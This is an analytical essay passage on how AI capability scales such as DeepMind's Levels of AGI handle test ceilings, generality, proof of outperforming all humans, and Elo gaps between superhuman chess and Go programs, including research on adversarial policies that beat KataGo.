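Other scales measure the margin between machine and human and then discard it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) describes a ladder of AI levels with superintelligence at the top. For each family of tasks, it takes the difference between the system's average quality and that of a group of experts, and divides it by the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that difference. A ratio of 2 or more counts as a pass. One condition for the top level depends on the share of families that the system passes, so a system with a ratio of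 2.1 in every family gets the same share as one with a ratio of 50. Keeping the ratios would preserve more information, but a higher ratio would not always mean a better system. The standard error shrinks as a test gets longer, so four times as many similar tasks would double the ratio of an unchanged system.

### When the test runs out first

A scale ceiling is the highest value a scale can give, however good the system is. A test can also have a ceiling, its maximum score, which may be well below what a system can do. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases systems of different ability get the same result.

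The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for people under 20, has six problems and a maximum score of 42 points. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35. A year later, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, also called Xiaohongshu, scored 42, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei's system Celia did the same, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42.

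These two systems tie with each other and with seven teenagers, and other systems probably match them. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the 2026 problems to four other leading models in an unofficial trial and reported that all four scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The contest cannot rank the systems of 2026 against each other, although it could show that they were better than those of 2025.

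A perfect score at the Olympiad beats 659 of the 666 contestants, or 98.9 percent, just below the 99 percent needed for Level 4 on the DeepMind scale. If the contestants were the comparison group and the Olympiad the only test, no system could rate above Expert, even one that could solve any problem in mathematics, because a perfect score can only tie with the other perfect scores. Counting a tie as half a win would raise the figure to 99.5 percent, enough for Exceptional but not for Superhuman.

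A harder test can tell these systems apart. In June 2026, a month before the Olympiad, the best AI model scored only 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, and fell short of top mathematicians (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). OpenAI's mathematical results in October have made that comparison out of date, but in June better systems could still have scored higher on the test.

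Models can quickly approach the maximum score on harder tests too. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Even a far better successor could gain at most 2.4 points on that version.

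Researchers call a test saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out a measure of this by Akhtar and colleagues. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the best model's score as a fraction, *s*<sub>5</sub> the fifth-best model's score and *n* the number of questions. The gap between the two models, compared with its uncertainty, is

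*R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / √{[*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)] / √*n*},

and the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the best model scores 80 percent on a test of 100 questions and the fifth-best scores 40 percent. Then *R* is 2 and the index is 0.02, which counts as low saturation. If they score 98 and 95 percent instead, *R* is 0.37 and the index is 0.87, which counts as high. A high index doesn't prove that a test has reached its ceiling, since five equally mediocre models would also produce one. And if all five models score 100 percent, as on the Olympiad, the index is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, even though the test cannot rank them.

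A harder test would not remove the scale's ceiling. Suppose mathematicians wrote a test with no maximum score, and the best person reached 400 points. The test would clearly show that a system with 40,000 points was better than one with 401, but both would be at Level 5 because both beat every human. The same is already true in chess, where programs can always be compared by playing each other, but Stockfish is at Level 5 and any stronger program will be too.

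Comparing two systems with the same grade requires checking their scores. If both have the maximum score, a better test might separate them. If their scores differ and both beat every human, the testers already know about a difference that the grade doesn't show.

### Generality has a top too

The DeepMind grid has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. A system that does most human intellectual tasks goes in the same general column as one that does all of them and many others that people cannot do.

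In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call the DeepMind grid a valuable starting point but argue that forecasting an AI agent's effects requires knowing more precisely how general it is. They propose a scale of generality with five steps above zero.

| Step | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
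| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several areas that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive areas | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all areas | None |

The five steps improve on the DeepMind rule in the middle of the range. That rule requires "most" tasks, which is roughly G.4, while the five steps separate a system that does most human tasks from one that does all of them. But the steps end there, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also measure generality by what people do. An open-ended label wouldn't be enough to remove the ceiling. The top step of their scale for the complexity of an agent's goals is called "unbounded", but it is still a single step.

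Morris and colleagues also foresee systems making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data, an ability beyond the human range. Their grid has no place to record how many such abilities a system has.

Some narrow programs already do things of this kind. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists examples that include working out passwords from the sound of typing and predicting a person's sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. Yampolskiy argues that no person without a computer could do these tasks or learn to do them efficiently. That is hard to prove, since few people have spent years trying, but it is plausible for at least some of the examples.

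The performance levels also fail to separate systems on such tasks. Suppose people can only guess whether a retina belongs to a man or a woman, so each of them is right about half the time. On a long enough test, a program that is right 60 percent of the time beats everyone, and so does one that is right 99 percent of the time. There are no skilled adults to define Levels 2 to 4, so a program that does even slightly better than chance is placed at Level 5.

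Tasks that no human can do rarely appear in general tests. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, because a task that everyone fails can't be used to measure differences between people. A list of faculties taken from psychology, like the ten that Burnell and colleagues use, is also based on human abilities.

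Counting every possible task instead would not work, because every system would get the same generality score. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, including problems with no pattern. Somebody therefore has to choose which tasks matter, and the choice can decide the result. Yampolskiy suggests that a single program combining the AI abilities of 2020 would already have outperformed any individual person on average across all possible areas. Such a program could still have failed at most office jobs.

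Measuring generality by human tasks is sensible because people know what those tasks are and care about them. But it gives generality a maximum, just as performance has one.

### Ceilings by design

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) also proposed a scale with a ceiling, this one deliberate. Its AGI Score runs from 0 to 100 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent has reached AGI. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. The score covers ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent.

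The AGI Score gives a system points, rather than a percentile, for completing tasks that well-educated people can usually do. A system that has completed them all can't gain any more. GPT-5 already had all 10 points in mathematics, which runs from arithmetic to calculus, so the OpenAI model that solved open research problems a year later could not score higher there.

This cap is useful because a system can reach 100 percent only by being good at everything on the list. Without it, enough extra points for mathematics could have hidden GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are measuring human-level AI and leaving out the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people, so their score has a lower ceiling than the DeepMind scale. A system that just matched a well-educated adult and one that outperformed every specialist in the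 world would both get 100 percent.

The best defence of the DeepMind scale is that Morris and colleagues designed it to describe progress on the path to AGI, a purpose stated in the title of their paper. Many earlier definitions of AGI fit best at Level 2, so the scale already continues three levels past them. It doesn't need to rank systems that beat every human to serve that purpose. Stopping there is also reasonable because comparing such systems with individual people provides no further information, so another level would need some other kind of measurement.

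For general systems this is a strong defence, at least for now. The best public models of late 2026 are probably still below Level 2, so a scale for them needs more detail at the bottom than at the top. But Morris and colleagues also wanted the scale to describe ASI, its top level, and they expected many of the most extreme risks to emerge there or one level below.

The defence is weaker for narrow systems, because many of them passed the human range long ago. Stockfish, for example, was already at Level 5 in 2023, and no improvement since could have raised its level.

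## What would show that a system outperforms 100 percent of humans?

Levels 2 to 4 of the DeepMind scale allow for some people who do better than the system, so testers can estimate these levels from a sample. Level 5 allows for none, so one person who does better makes the rating false, even if the testers never meet that person. Testers first have to decide who counts as a human for this purpose and what counts as doing better.

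### Which humans, and under what conditions?

Morris and colleagues do not specify whether "100% of humans" means everyone alive, everyone who has ever lived or everyone who ever will. Testers can only compare a system with living people. A chess program can analyze a dead champion's games but can't play against the champion. Future people are a bigger problem because they may be stronger, partly from learning from the machines. Many Go players, including professionals, already practice with KataGo, a free Go program, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) studies what people learn from such programs. A program that beats everyone today could lose to someone who trained with it for ten years, so a Level 5 rating needs a date.

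The result also depends on whether the system is compared with individuals or teams. Suppose a test has 20 questions in each of five fields. Each specialist answers all 20 in one field and five in each of the others, for a total of 40. A system that answers 80 beats every specialist, but a team of five specialists, one from each field, answers all 100. The 2023 scale compares systems with individuals, so the system would still be Superhuman on this test.

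The result depends even more on which tools people may use. If they may use any tool, including the system itself, they can copy its answers and tie with it, so no system could outperform everyone. If they may use no tools, a pocket calculator outperforms everyone at multiplying ten-digit numbers. A sensible rule would be in between, such as allowing the tools that people in the field normally use.

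Whether a system outperforms every human can depend on how much time each side has. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and the search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that one version of KataGo played about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and much better than the best person in the world with 4,096 visits per move. People can also do more with extra time. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any scientist can, but a scientist with a laboratory and several months may be able to measure the shape directly. AlphaFold is therefore superhuman at predicting shapes, but not necessarily at finding them by any available means.

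A system may be better on average but not every time. A program that wins 60 percent of its games against the world champion is the stronger player, but it has less than a 1 percent chance of winning ten games in a row. If Level 5 required a win every time, hardly any system would qualify in a game that involves a lot of luck, such as backgammon.

### Why a sample cannot settle it

Suppose the testers agree on all this, pick *n* people at random, and find that the system beats every one of them. Some people outside the sample might still be able to beat it. Let *p* be their share of the whole population. Each random pick had a probability of 1 − *p* of not being one of these people, so the probability that the sample included none of them was (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

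If *p* were large, such a clean record would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce the record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

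Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. The table applies it to a population of a million skilled adults.

| People tested, all beaten | Share who could still win, at 95 percent confidence | Number among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Up to 9.5% | 95,000 |
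| 300 | Up to 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Up to 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Up to 0.01% | 100 |

If a system outperforms everyone in a random sample of 300 people, testers can be 95 percent confident that it outperforms at least 99 percent of the population, which is the threshold for Level 4 (Exceptional). With a sample of 3,000, they can claim 99.9 percent at the same confidence, which is still Level 4. A larger sample lowers the upper limit on the share of people the system might not outperform, but never to zero.

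Suppose a system is being tested for Level 5, and exactly one person in a population of one million can beat it. A random sample of *n* people misses that person with probability 1 − *n*/1,000,000. Testers would need a sample of 950,000 people to reduce that probability to 5 percent.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that one test is enough to tell whether a person is better than the system. Someone who would beat the system in six games out of ten has a 40 percent chance of losing a single game, and the testers would then wrongly count that person as worse than the system.

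Beating the best score in a sample doesn't show that a system outperforms everyone, because the best person in a sample is rarely the best in the population. In a random sample of 1,000 people from a population of one million, the top scorer has a 90 percent chance of ranking between about 50th and 3,000th in the population. If skill follows a bell curve, that range covers 1.1 standard deviations, while the same sample would locate the median person within a range of about 0.13. The top score depends on one person, and estimating how much better people outside the sample might be requires an assumption about the part of the curve where testers have the least data.

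Burnell and colleagues, who propose testing AI systems against a large sample of adults, acknowledge this problem in a footnote. They write that requiring a system to match the sample's maximum would be a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Their paper uses the two standards inconsistently. The text describes a hypothetical system as scoring at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, while the chart's caption says the same system outperforms the sample maximum in all of them. In a sample of 1,000, up to ten people could beat the system in any given faculty under the first description, but nobody in the sample could under the second. The inconsistency may be only an editing error, but the same distinction separates Level 4 from Level 5.

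### Finding the best people

A random sample is unnecessary in fields where the best people are easy to find. Chess and Go have rating lists, and tournaments that strong players have good reasons to enter. ELF OpenGo, a program from 2018, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. If it had played 20 random Go players instead, the result would have left open the possibility that 14 percent of players could beat it. Because its opponents were among the best, the result is strong evidence that it outperforms almost everyone, provided that a program that beats the best players also beats weaker ones.

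In protein-structure prediction, scientists and programs can predict the shape of the same protein, and a laboratory can then measure it, so nobody has to rely on opinion to judge the predictions. The field is also small enough for testers to know who its leading scientists are.

Most intellectual work has neither rankings nor right answers of this kind. Nobody knows who in the world is best at explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient or planning a school timetable. The best person may never have entered a contest or published anything. This makes Level 5 much harder to establish for a general system than for a chess program, since a general system would have to outperform everyone at most intellectual tasks. A claim that a system is an ASI would probably rest on evidence from a few fields with known champions and weaker evidence from the others.

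### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Even in chess and Go, researchers disagree about which programs belong at the top level. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* places Deep Blue and AlphaGo at Level 4 but AlphaZero and Stockfish at Level 5, without explaining the difference. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. If winning a match against the best person were enough, both would arguably qualify for Level 5.

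One possible explanation is that Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov, and AlphaGo lost one of its five against Lee. A person has practically no chance of winning even one game against modern versions of Stockfish. If so, Level 5 requires winning nearly every time, and a program that is only better on average belongs at Level 4. But Morris and colleagues do not state this rule, and they describe all their placements as approximate.

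The name "AlphaGo" also covers several programs. For this entry, Morris and colleagues cite the 2016 paper and a 2017 paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, which won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. It is hard to see why AlphaGo Zero should rank below AlphaZero, its close successor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* lists AlphaGo's May 2017 victory under "superhuman level". AlphaGo won that match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none.

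*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) cites the DeepMind scale and reports that AlphaGo "is rated superhuman", although the scale puts it one level lower. The paper also gives the threshold for the top level as more than 100 percent, which no system could reach. These are small mistakes in a paper mainly about other things, but they show how easily readers treat beating the champion as the same as outperforming 100 percent of humans.

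The evidence for placing AlphaZero at the superhuman level is indirect. Its developers tested it mainly against other programs, which were already stronger than any person, so the argument is that if AlphaZero beats a program that beats every human, it must beat every human too. A 2022 experiment with KataGo showed that this kind of reasoning can fail, although it seems safe and earlier researchers had argued that in real games such as Go it becomes more reliable as players get stronger.

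### How strong Go programs lost

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, an "adversary", solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to its inner workings. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo had ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is bad at Go and loses to ordinary amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering it into a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo often estimates its own chances of winning at above 99 percent until just before the game turns.

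People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer during play, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes the strategy as simple enough to teach a person, though Pelrine is an unusually strong amateur, and beginners might not be able to use it. Other players have since beaten several more top programs in the same way.

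KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was to train a version of KataGo through nine rounds against ever newer adversaries. The other was to build a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defence.

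| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the known positions, 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on the known positions, 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, first adversary again | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, second adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs rarely lost to the adversaries they had trained against, and new adversaries usually needed more computing power or won less often. But none of the defences stopped every new attack, and a human expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the defended programs was as robust as a human player, who can easily learn to avoid these losses.

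### Does KataGo outperform all humans?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post, argues that the best Go programs don't outperform everyone if strong amateurs can reliably beat them. Commenters objected that the credit belonged to a machine, which had used a lot of computation to find the strategy that people were only carrying out. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says that the computer won the game. This seems right for Pelrine, who had no help during play. The objection would be stronger if a person had to memorize thousands of machine-made moves without understanding them.

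People close to the research now qualify the word "superhuman". Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the team has started to write "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

On the DeepMind scale, the answer depends on how testers compare players. If KataGo and 1,000 people all played each other once, KataGo might beat 999 of them and lose to one amateur who knows the strategy. KataGo would have the most wins, unless one person beat the other 999 people and tied with it. The amateur would lose to many of the professionals, so KataGo would outperform the amateur by total wins but not in their direct match.

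Ranking by total wins is closer to how the lower levels work, since a percentile compares everyone's score on the same test. KataGo could therefore keep a Level 5 rating for Go as people normally play it. But Morris and colleagues also describe an ASI as working "at a level that no human can match", and Pelrine's results would badly surprise anyone who relied on that description. If all 1,000 people learned the strategy, KataGo could also finish last, and its rating would drop even though the program had not changed.

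This history also makes a long unbeaten record weaker evidence. KataGo came out in 2019, and many strong players studied it and played against it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited this weakness before they did. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. Unbeaten records need the same check, since thousands of ordinary games did not reveal KataGo's weakness but a deliberate search did. A convincing test for Level 5 should give strong people time to study the system, a reward for beating it and the help of programs that look for its weaknesses.

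### A definition from game theory

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, offers a more formal definition. It covers two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened. Because going first can be an advantage, the players swap roles and repeat the game. One player outperforms the other if their expected payoff is higher, however often they repeat it. A general AI is superhuman if it meets three conditions:

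1. It outperforms a representative human in at least one game.
2. The human does not outperform it in any game.
3. Experts do not judge its strategy below average in any game.

Ismail's criterion is easier to satisfy than Level 5 in one way and harder in another. An AI that beat the human at chess and tied at everything else would qualify, whereas the DeepMind scale requires a general system to win at most tasks. But a single game in which the human did better would disqualify the AI, while the DeepMind scale allows some weak tasks. Ismail also compares the AI with one representative person rather than with everyone, so there is no need to find the best person in the world, but the result depends on who the representative is.

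Ismail then proves that no such AI can exist if the human can read its strategy, always chooses the best reply to it, and remains unpredictable to the AI. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. Continuing makes a pot grow, and stopping ends the game and gives the player who stopped the larger share. If both players always chose the best reply to each other, the first player would stop immediately and get very little. In experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn more, so an AI that stopped immediately would play below average and fail the third condition. But if the AI is reasonably likely to continue, a human who has read its strategy can stop at the most profitable moment and earn more than the AI, so the AI fails the second condition.

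The assumptions are very strong. Companies can keep an AI's strategy secret, and no real person could work out the best reply to a large program in every game. Ismail accepts that a superhuman AI remains possible if any one of the three assumptions fails. The Go experiments, however, partly met the first assumption. The adversary could not read KataGo's code, but it could query KataGo's network without limit, which was enough to find a winning strategy. A system that is far better than people meeting it for the first time can still lose to people who have studied it.

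Only perfect play would rule out such a defeat, and Go is too complex for any current program to play perfectly. Checkers is simpler, and Ismail notes that Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2007 that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A program that plays checkers perfectly can't lose to anyone, and we can know this without testing it against people. But a person who also makes no mistakes will draw with it, so even this program might not outperform 100 percent of humans.

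## How much can two superhuman systems differ?

Two systems that both beat every human can be nearly equal in skill or very far apart. In fast chess games, the January 2026 version of Stockfish is about as far ahead of the 2016 version as the world's top-ranked player is of an ordinary master, although both versions are far too strong for any person. In noughts and crosses, no system can be better than a competent adult, who already plays perfectly. The best measurements of the gaps between superhuman systems come from chess, Go and the prediction of protein shapes.

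### The Elo rating

Chess programs have gone on playing each other for decades after outgrowing human opponents. Testers turn the results into Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how a match between them will go. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

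where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points, 10<sup>−400/400</sup> is 0.1, so *E* is 1/1.1, or 0.909.

| Rating gap | Expected score per game | Points in a 100-game match | Ratio of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50 to 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 64 to 36 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 91 to 9 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 99 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten. Turning the formula round gives the gap that a match result implies:

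*d* = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*E* / (1 − *E*)).

Unlike percentiles, Elo ratings have no maximum. A program that wins 64 percent of the points in its games against another is rated 100 Elo points higher, whether both are beginners or far better than any person.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player in a group would not change any predictions. A rating is meaningful only within a group whose members have played each other or are linked through common opponents.

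### Engines against people, and old engines against new

Magnus Carlsen led the International Chess Federation's rating list in May 2026 with 2840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). Stockfish 19 has a rating of 3905 on Pohl's (2026) list of chess engines. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the gap would be 1,065 points, and Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 460 games against Stockfish.

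Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish 19's from games against other programs, so the two are not on the same scale. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905, calculates the other ratings from that, and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to avoid confusion with human ratings. Stockfish 18's ratings show how much a program's rating depends on the list. Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobby project, tests it at several speeds, and Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives its ratings in two chess variants that shuffle the back-row pieces.

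| List | Type of game | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | Standard chess, 8 seconds each plus 0.08 per move | 3553 |
| Computer Chess Index | Standard chess, 2 minutes 24 seconds each plus 1.12 seconds per move | 3665 |
| Banks | Chess324 | 3829 |
| Pohl | Standard chess, 30 minutes each plus 5 seconds per move | 3875 |
| Banks | Fischer Random chess | 4093 |

The highest figure is 540 points above the lowest. None of them is wrong, but subtracting Carlsen's 2840 from them would give gaps ranging from 713 to 1,253 points. The Stockfish project's FAQ says a human-scale rating is almost impossible to obtain, because a person would have to keep playing until they had at least a handful of wins and draws. If the true gap were 800 points, a person would need about 500 games to score five points (one for a win, half for a draw). At four hours a game, that would take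 2,000 hours.

Comparing engines with each other is much easier. Computer Chess Index runs all versions of Stockfish on the same type of processor, so the differences come from the software. At the fastest speed, Stockfish 8, from November 2016, has a rating of 3032, which is 521 points below Stockfish 18. With that gap, Stockfish 18 should score 95 percent of the points in games between them. Carlsen's rating is a similar distance, 540 points, above the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title.

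The gap depends on how long the programs may think. With a minute each, it falls to 348 points, and with 2 minutes 24 seconds it is 356. Extra time helps the older program find moves it would otherwise miss, and both programs make fewer losing mistakes. The gap between two superhuman programs therefore has no single value, even on one list.

Systems differ by more when the hardware differs too. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 435 combinations of program and machine. The leader, a version of Leela Chess Zero, was rated 3610, while an older program on a small dedicated chess computer was rated 2924. With a gap of 686 points, the leader is expected to score 98 percent against the older program.

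The difference can also be expressed in time. The Stockfish team reports that Stockfish 17 analyzes games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. In 2020, the team estimated that Stockfish 11 could play the human champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about five seconds for the whole game if the champion had 90 minutes. The team put version 11 only 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. The DeepMind scale lists both AlphaZero and Stockfish at its top level.

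### How draws shrink the gap

The best engines now make so few mistakes that most of their games end in draws, and a draw moves two players' scores closer together. In an example from Stockfish's FAQ, one engine wins 19 games, loses two and draws 79. This is a convincing victory, but the winner's score is only 58.5 percent, which the formula converts to a rating lead of 60 points.

Draws also shrink the measured gap in real tests. Schröder, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, reports 3,000 games between Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 15. The newer program won 916, lost 142 and drew 1,942, for a score of 62.9 percent and a gap of 92 rating points. Without the draws, its ratio of more than six wins per loss would imply a gap of about 324 points.

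Leaving out the draws would also be misleading, because a program that draws almost every game against a rival is not dominating it. But a 92-point gap between two club players, who make many mistakes and draw fewer games, means that each often beats the other, while the same gap between two top engines can mean that the weaker one hardly ever wins.

Engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their longer games from the normal starting position or any balanced opening. Testers therefore start many games from positions that favor one side and let each engine play both sides. Even so, 63 percent of the 27,000 games on Pohl's current list were draws. White, the side with the advantage, won 9,835 games and Black won 40. These openings increase the measured differences between engines, so a rating gap partly depends on the tester's choice of positions.

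This also affects claims about progress. The developers report gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 over 16, up to 46 for 18 over 17, and up to 44 for 19 over 18, which would total up to 136 points in a little over three years. The total is 94 on Pohl's list, where the games are long.

### Giving away a piece

People can still take part in the comparison if the engine starts with a handicap, such as "knight odds", where it begins without one of its knights. Between masters of equal strength, losing a knight for nothing normally decides the game. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, and several people working independently of the regular project have built special versions of it for such matches.

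| Human opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14 to 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet, which is faster than blitz | Drew the match |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
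| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| 17 club players and masters | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

Nakamura was second on the May 2026 world list. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela handicap project, co-wrote an earlier engine, Komodo. He writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the missing rook to make more of a difference. The Lenderman result is from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

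A public challenge in 2026 used an even larger handicap. Leela played without its queen and its opponent without one knight, and the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games would win $300. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won by 20 to 14. Leela often steered games into blocked positions where the extra material was hard to use, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

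Blitz exaggerates the engine's advantage, because people make more mistakes when they have only seconds to think. After the grandmaster Awonder Liang won only one of 14 games with an extra knight, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) concluded that even strong players needed more time to stay competitive. Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) records that Benjamin then played eight slow games with an extra knight and led 4 to 3 before the last one.

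The last row of the table comes from an event in Jerusalem in November 2025. The players had an average rating of 2166 and plenty of time, while Leela played at blitz speed against up to a dozen of them at once. Every player who won a game scored at least 97 percent on a computer's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with 92 percent. From these results, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a fair slow match needs an opponent rated about 2400 if Leela starts without a rook and about 2600 if it starts without a knight.

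Two superhuman programs would both beat everyone without a handicap, but playing people with a handicap can show which program is stronger. A chess engine that breaks even with 2400-rated players after giving up a rook is stronger than one that breaks even with 2000-rated players on the same terms.

However, winning at a handicap takes a different ability from winning at normal chess. Leela's results improved greatly when the handicap project switched to a neural network trained for such games. A side that starts a rook down would presumably always lose to perfect play, so it has to choose moves that a person is likely to answer badly. A specialized version of Leela could be better at this than a program that would beat it in an ordinary match. The handicap results are therefore better evidence of how far people are from perfect play than of which engine is strongest.

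### Successive versions of AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's Go programs improved faster than chess engines. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) published Elo ratings for four versions of AlphaGo.

| Version | Rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
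| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online around the start of 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 Elo points over Master predicts a score of 87 percent, close to the 89 percent it achieved in their match. AlphaGo Zero came less than two years after AlphaGo Lee, which had already beaten one of the best players in the world. Its rating is 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's, which predicts that AlphaGo Zero would lose about one game in 4,100 between them.

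A match can confirm a gap of 327 Elo points, but a gap of 1,446 is too large to confirm this way. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. By the rule of three, that score is consistent with a loss rate of up to 3 percent, so at 95 percent confidence it shows only that the gap was at least about 600 points. Estimating larger gaps requires a chain of programs of intermediate strength, each playing the programs closest to it in strength.

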